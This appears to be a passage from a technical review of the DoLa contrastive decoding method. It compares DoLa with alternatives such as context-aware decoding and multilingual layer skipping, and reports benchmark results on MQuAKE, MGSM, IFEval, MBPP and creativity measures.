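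An alternative, tested in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is to run the model with and without the supplied facts and subtract the second prediction from the first, which strengthens whatever the prompt has added. This raised accuracy on MQuAKE from 63.8% to 84.6% for Llama-2-13B-chat and from 31.6% to 54.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but generation took about 1.6 times as long. The contrast has to be weak. Raising its weight from 0.2 to 0.5 cut the 13B model's accuracy to 48.5%, well below the 63.8% it reached without the method.

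Context-aware decoding, which uses the same idea, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on altered passages from 60.6% to 74.2% in Gema and colleagues' tests. Both methods replace DoLa's contrast between layers, and neither can help when the prompt supplies no new information.

### Early readouts in the wrong language

A model that writes in Chinese or French may still predict English words in its early layers. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, gave Mistral-7B arithmetic problems in Chinese and recorded the top token at every layer. Where the final layer produced a Chinese character, the top token was not Chinese until the last few layers.

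They explain this with a three-phase account of language models that Wendler and colleagues proposed in 2024. The lower layers process the context, the middle layers form a concept of the next word, and the top layers convert that concept into the target language, a step that an early readout skips.

Suppose, for example, that a model is writing French and its final layer gives "chat" (cat) a probability of 0.50 and "chien" (dog) 0.20. The contrast layer gives the English word "cat" 0.60, "chat" 0.00002 and "chien" 0.000004. Subtracting the score for "cat" has no effect, because the plausibility cut-off already excludes the word. The ratio of final to contrast probability is 25,000 for "chat" and 50,000 for "chien", so DoLa writes "chien". Its choice depends on tiny early probabilities that may carry no useful information.

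To fix this, Zhu and colleagues build the weaker prediction by skipping a block of lower layers and running all the layers above it, so the conversion still takes place. The block is an eighth of the network, or four layers in a 32-layer model. In the simpler version, the program picks the block at random for each problem, starting between layer 4 and the middle of the network. In the other version, it ends the block where the entropy of the early readouts drops sharply, which Zhu and colleagues take as the start of the concept phase.

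They tested both versions on MGSM, which has 250 school-level arithmetic problems in each of 11 languages. The table gives accuracy for plain decoding, DoLa, random skipping and entropy-based skipping, in that order. DoLa used the lower half of the layers.

| Model | English | Average of the ten other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.6 / 46.0 / 50.4 / 54.0 | 22.4 / 22.8 / 27.1 / 26.2 |
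| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2 / 11.2 / 20.8 / 24.0 | 9.6 / 5.2 / 10.9 / 10.8 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 29.6 / 27.2 / 29.6 / 30.0 | 13.1 / 13.5 / 14.8 / 14.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.6 / 56.8 / 59.2 / 54.4 | 36.6 / 36.0 / 41.0 / 39.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 34.8 / 32.8 / 36.4 / 34.8 | 13.6 / 14.0 / 15.6 / 16.0 |

Both versions of layer skipping beat plain decoding and DoLa in languages other than English on all five models. The gains over plain decoding were largest on Mistral and Llama 3, at about three to five points. In Bengali, random skipping raised Llama 3's accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

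The results are weaker evidence that language makes DoLa fail. DoLa did not lose more points in the other languages than in English on any model. DeepSeek-7B was the only model with a clear loss outside English, and it lost six points in English too. English accuracy on 250 problems has a standard error of up to three points, so small differences between the columns mean little, but DoLa's problem on these models also appeared in English. On three larger sets of English problems, DoLa lowered average accuracy by 6.5 points on DeepSeek and 3.3 on Llama 3, did not change it on Mistral, and raised it by 1.3 on each of the other two models.

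Besides changing the language of the weaker prediction, Zhu and colleagues used a weighted contrast that is gentler than DoLa's. The weighting may account for some of the difference between the two methods, especially on DeepSeek.

An ablation on Mistral shows that the weighting alone does not produce the gain. When the program skipped the chosen block and also left out all the layers above it, average accuracy over the 11 languages fell from 29.2% to 24.3% with random skipping and from 28.7% to 22.9% with entropy-based skipping. Plain decoding scored 24.5%. (The published average for the random version is 26.7%, but the 11 scores listed beside it average 24.3%.)

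The top layers therefore matter, probably for more than translation. In the same ablation, leaving them out cut the entropy-based version's accuracy from 54.0% to 45.2% in English, where no translation is needed. *PruneCD* attributes the sharpening of probabilities to the top layers, and losing that sharpening would explain a drop in any language.

Reading out a prediction from an early layer causes the language mismatch, at least in models that work partly in English. Layer skipping is a tested fix, but it takes more compute than DoLa's early readouts because a 32-layer model has to run at least 14 of its layers a second time for each token.

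### Instructions and the T5 models

Most language models today, including all those tested above, use a single stack of layers to process the prompt and generate the reply. Google's T5 models use two stacks, an encoder that processes the whole prompt and a decoder that generates the reply. Each decoder layer draws on the encoder's output through cross-attention. In *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025) adapted DoLa to FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They took early readouts from the decoder's even-numbered layers and added a weighted contrast to the final logits.

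They tested four model sizes on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as using a given keyword or avoiding commas. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed.

| Model | Plain decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Small | 20.4 | 22.9 |
| FLAN-T5-Base | 26.4 | 23.0 |
| FLAN-T5-Large | 26.9 | 26.7 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 28.8 | 25.3 |

DoLa often helped with required keywords and hurt with rules about how a reply must start or end, which the totals don't show. In one example, the prompt asked for a blog post ending with "Naomi thanks you for reading." FLAN-T5-XL without DoLa wrote only that sentence, which passes the automatic check. Adding DoLa produced a short post about the environment that left out the ending. GPT-4 gave this post 7.5 out of 10 and the single sentence 5.5, so the lower IFEval score is partly due to a check that a useless reply can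 pass.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the middle and final layers both contained the required ending, so the subtraction cancelled it and favoured the natural prose that the final layers had added. The loss of supplied facts has the same explanation. The contrast does little to strengthen an instruction that the model has already taken into account by the contrast layer.

In one example, the instruction required the keyword "lacking". Across the 24 decoder layers of FLAN-T5-Large, the word ranked 192nd in the vocabulary at layer 2, 5,585th at layer 8, 1,156th at layer 16, 180th at layer 22 and 5th at the final layer. Because it rose so late, DoLa's contrast between layers moved it to first place, and the output followed the instruction.

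In this example, divergence from the final layer increased with depth, from 0.0016 at layer 2 to 0.0266 at layer 22, so the divergence rule would pick layer 22, just before the end. In LLaMA-7B, by contrast, the rule most often picked the word embedding when all the early layers were available.

Sun and colleagues attribute the unstable rankings to repeated cross-attention, which reintroduces the prompt at every decoder layer. This is plausible, but they traced only one word in one reply and did not run the same trace on a decoder-only model. The losses on IFEval seem to be specific to encoder-decoder models. In Gema and colleagues' tests, DoLa changed the instruction-following rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct by less than half a percentage point, whether it drew the contrasting layer from the lower or upper half of the model.

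No one has shown how to fix DoLa on T5. Sun and colleagues instead calculated a direction that separates following an instruction from reciting a memorised phrase, and added it to the hidden state of one middle decoder layer. On MemoTrap, where the model has to end a familiar proverb with an unexpected word, this raised FLAN-T5-Large's accuracy from 52.0% to 99.7%. The method needs labelled examples, and they used 100 from the same benchmark. They did not test it on IFEval, where DoLa had lowered scores.

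### Code and varied writing

The largest loss outside the MQuAKE tests was in programming. Subbalakshmi and colleagues ran CodeLlama-7B on 427 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, and DoLa cut the number it solved from 138 to 59. They do not explain the drop. The contrast may discourage the model from repeating names from the prompt exactly, which code requires. The choice of layers may also be responsible, since they again used only the upper half. A run with the lower half would show whether it is.

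DoLa may also make output slightly less varied. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, measured how many techniques a model's programming solutions used that human solutions did not, and how rarely its stories repeated word sequences. On programming, DoLa lowered most scores by 0.5% to 2.5% of their original value. On stories, it lowered scores by about 8% for Llama 1B and by 2% to 3% for Llama 8B and Mistral 7B.

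Banerjee and colleagues suspect that DoLa subtracts layers that matter for creativity, because simple classifiers predicted original solutions best from the early layers. But originality can be predictable from a layer that doesn't produce it, and DoLa leaves the hidden states unchanged. For the stories, a simpler explanation is that DoLa is known to produce repetitive text, and the score falls whenever a word sequence recurs.
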